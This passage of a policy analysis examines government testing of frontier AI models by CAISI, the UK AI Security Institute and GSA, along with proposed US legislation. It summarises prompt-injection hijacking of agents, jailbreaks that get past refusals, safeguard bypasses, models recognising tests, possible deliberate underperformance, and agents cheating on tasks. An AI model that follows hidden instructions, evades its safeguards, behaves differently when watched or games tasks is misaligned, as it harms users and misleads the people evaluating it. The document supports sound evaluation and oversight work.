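Developers take part by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work is classified. The developer receives the findings and decides what to change.

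CAISI concentrates on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and the risks of foreign models. In August 2026 the White House completed a separate voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The National Security Agency has a key role in it. The agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

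### Two published evaluations

CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately by CAISI. In one security test, each model acted as an assistant working on a user's task, and evaluators hid an attacker's instructions in the material it had to read. Assistants built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions, for example by sending phishing emails or running malware in a simulation. In another test, evaluators made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, wording that gets around a model's training to refuse. The DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of the requests and the American models with 8 percent.

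A buyer could use this evaluation, because it names products and compares them on the same tasks. But CAISI is not neutral, because its official duties include assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. The differences between the products are too large to be explained by this lack of neutrality, though it may explain which models get a public report. The recent assessments that NIST advertises cover the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both are open-weight, so CAISI can test them without the developers' consent. Most of its evaluations of American models under the agreements seem to have stayed private.

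The second evaluation is DualChem, a set of chemistry questions that the testing company Scale AI developed with CAISI and published in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, which experts chose and PhD-level reviewers checked. Most earlier tests in this area used plainly harmful requests, while DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could help either a drug company or a poisoner.

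Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. They were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. The models and the experts often rated the danger of a question differently. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

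The finding about refusals is more useful, since a developer could act on it for all its customers. The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. Scale wanted to know how much a model helps a novice, known as uplift, but scores on written questions are only indirect evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory with that help. The scores are also subject to sampling error. If the 600 questions were a random sample of all such questions, a score of 67 percent would have a margin of error of about four points either way, enough to make the ranking of closely matched models uncertain.

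### The British institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests models before and after release by agreement with developers, and NIST lists joint work between the institute and CAISI.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The models could complete about 9 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and about half by 2025. Testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system they examined. They also found that safeguards could improve quickly. An expert took about 10 minutes to break one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

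Those results show that developers can make misuse harder and that testers can measure the improvement. They are less useful for choosing a supplier because the institute reports trends across models without identifying which model got which result.

The institute has had a clearer influence through its software. In 2024 it released Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, and outside researchers adopted it. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes benchmark results for leading models, runs many of its tests on Inspect. Researchers also reused the federal HTTPS scanner. In both cases the government spread a method of measurement rather than what the method measured.

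### Fixes for every customer

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes the best-documented effect on a commercial product. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new vulnerabilities. An attacker who combined them with other techniques could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse.

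This is OpenAI's own account, and a private security researcher might have found the same flaws a few weeks later. Still, the government found them first, and fixing them protected businesses and individuals with no connection to CAISI. FedRAMP rarely produced such technical improvements because providers limited so many of their changes to a government version.

Fixes like these depend on testers with unusual skills or information, and on developers who want to cooperate. A developer can decline a fix that is expensive or makes its product less useful. The government does not need to be a customer. CAISI could have found the same flaws if no agency had ever bought ChatGPT.

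### Who relies on the results

GSA runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can try models from several companies. When the platform launched, GSA said staff could use it before deciding what to buy. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi (2026).

In March 2026 GSA and CAISI agreed to improve the testing on USAi. CAISI would supply tools and help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and the two would write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), they would also test models in users' workflows and help agencies measure performance after deployment.

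None of this makes a purchase depend on test results. GSA describes resources that agencies "can use" but states no required test or minimum score. Its new contract clause comes closest to setting a condition, by giving GSA the right to test models for ideological content, but that clause sets no passing score either. Officials may well avoid a model that did badly on USAi, but suppliers have no written requirement to plan for.

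Outside the federal government, the results have even less formal weight. NIST's and GSA's announcements name no private buyer or insurer that relies on them, and insurers could hardly use reports they are not allowed to read to price policies. Other governments share methods with CAISI and sometimes run tests with it, but that does not mean they accept its results in place of their own. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's app from government devices early in 2025, months before CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek. They were mainly worried about where the data went, which CAISI's tests of jailbreaks and hijacking did not address.

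### Obstacles to reuse

Test results for AI models go out of date faster than cloud security assessments. CAISI assessed DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and had to assess the next version the following April. The tests themselves also lose their value once developers have seen them, because models learn the answers or developers train towards them. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that DualChem's questions had to be new to the models.

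NIST also keeps its test questions hidden. Its AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, grades models on data that nobody else has (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Hidden questions keep a test fresh for longer, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are any good, so they have to trust NIST. Hiding the questions also doesn't help when a test has become too easy.

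Secrecy is a larger problem when it covers the testing rules as well as the test questions. The White House had not published its August framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement that month. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

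Officials have a good reason to keep some details of these tests secret, since a detailed account of how a model helped evaluators break into a network would also help criminals. But that doesn't justify hiding which abilities the government tests, who takes part, or what happens when a model does alarmingly well. NIST publishes the specifications for cryptographic modules and a list of the products that have passed. It could publish similar information about AI models without releasing the test questions.

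Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 times in 100, and a group of people about 92 times. Newer models are probably better at telling them apart. If a model refuses a dangerous request only because it suspects a test, the refusal is little evidence of how it would behave in real use.

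This matters most for tests of how a model chooses to behave. Tests of whether it can solve a chemistry problem are more reliable because the model normally has no reason to get the answer wrong, although one that expected a high score to bring restrictions might. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, for instance by building them from real conversations, and can keep measuring after release. Agents can also cheat more simply, by finding the answer to a task without doing the task. CAISI has published research on this, and reviewing the agent's actions often catches it.

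The most basic obstacle is that nobody has agreed what result is good enough. On DualChem, a chemical company would like a model that scores 90 percent, while a counter-terrorism official might prefer 20 percent. Everybody wants models to refuse dangerous requests, but even a perfect score on a refusal test doesn't rule out failures. By the usual statistical rule, a model that refused all 600 dangerous requests in a test could still comply with as many as one in 200, and a popular service handles a great many requests.

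A test can be useful without a pass mark if its readers know what to look for and can choose another product. SOC 2 reports have no pass mark, and cloud customers read them and make up their own minds. This approach worked less well when FedRAMP reviewed Microsoft's GCC High, because reviewers left the judgement to agencies that already depended on the product. A more practical standard for AI models might compare each model with others on sale or with the developer's previous one, and require the developer to explain any sharp drop in resistance to jailbreaks before release.

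### Could it work like FedRAMP?

FedRAMP's idea of assessing a service once for many customers suits AI models better than it suited cloud services in one way. Developers prefer to maintain a single main model, so the model CAISI examines is closer to what private customers buy. The government also does the testing itself, which avoids relying on assessors paid by the companies they assess.

In other ways, government tests fit private buyers' needs less well. CAISI often tests a model without its safeguards, which shows officials what could happen if the model were stolen or its filters failed. A hospital wants to know how the product it would use behaves with the filters on, inside software that adds its own instructions. Tests in ordinary workflows, like those GSA and CAISI plan for USAi, would be more useful to the hospital, because a federal office and a private insurer face much the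 same risks when they summarise claims.

FedRAMP also has legal force that model testing lacks. An agency must presume that another agency's FedRAMP assessment is adequate, but it doesn't have to presume the same of a CAISI result, and suppliers don't need a CAISI result to sell.

Before testing could spread as a requirement, the method would have to be stable enough for suppliers to prepare for it. CAISI has only partly achieved this. Its draft practices for measuring uplift are open for public comment until 22 February 2027, and NIST has separately advised evaluators to state the statistical assumptions behind their scores. Results would also have to be public, at least in summary and by model, and an organization that gives suppliers access to customers would have to require them. GSA could do so by refusing to list untested models on USAi. The large cloud companies through which businesses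 buy models could also require results, and would probably have more influence because they reach far more private customers.

The government has the power to meet the first two conditions, method and publication. The third condition decided most of the earlier cases, and no one currently meets it. I expect government tests to keep improving products through private fixes while remaining nearly invisible to buyers.

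### Proposals to require evaluation

The White House has so far relied on promises. In late September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a commitment to independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December officials and company leaders set a deadline of 31 December for the companies to hire outside safety auditors, with dates for control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). These auditors will work for the companies they audit, as FedRAMP's assessors do.

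ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wrote to Senate leaders with other organisations, argues that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow. It wants compulsory, independent audits with binding standards set by the government. The case for compulsory testing is strongest for developers that do not want to be tested, because a voluntary scheme may miss them. However, a test fixed in law could become outdated while companies continued to pass it. A law can avoid this by letting a regulator update the tests, though the regulator then needs enough skilled staff to do so.

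Congress has not settled on a bill. Senate negotiators considered a duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal testing role (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

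Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act was introduced in the House in July. The bill would have required independent audits, incident reports and model cards, which are similar to system cards, with duties that varied by developer size. Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, has since revised it without the formal support of its Republican author, Jay Obernolte.

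*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that revision with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy (House, both parties) | Schiff (Senate, Democrat) | Trahan (House, Democrat) |
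| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer must do | Meet government safety standards before using a model internally or releasing it | Obtain a licence before release | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |

Under the MONITOR Act, no customer could buy an unlicensed model, which would give testing the gatekeeper it now lacks. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that the "voluntary" tests are already less optional than the word implies. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, letting CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and making developers liable for some unintended harm their models do to others.

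As of 4 December 2026, none of these proposals was law, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to introduce it again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. Even if the new Congress passed it in its first month, routine government testing would not be compulsory until the summer of 2028.
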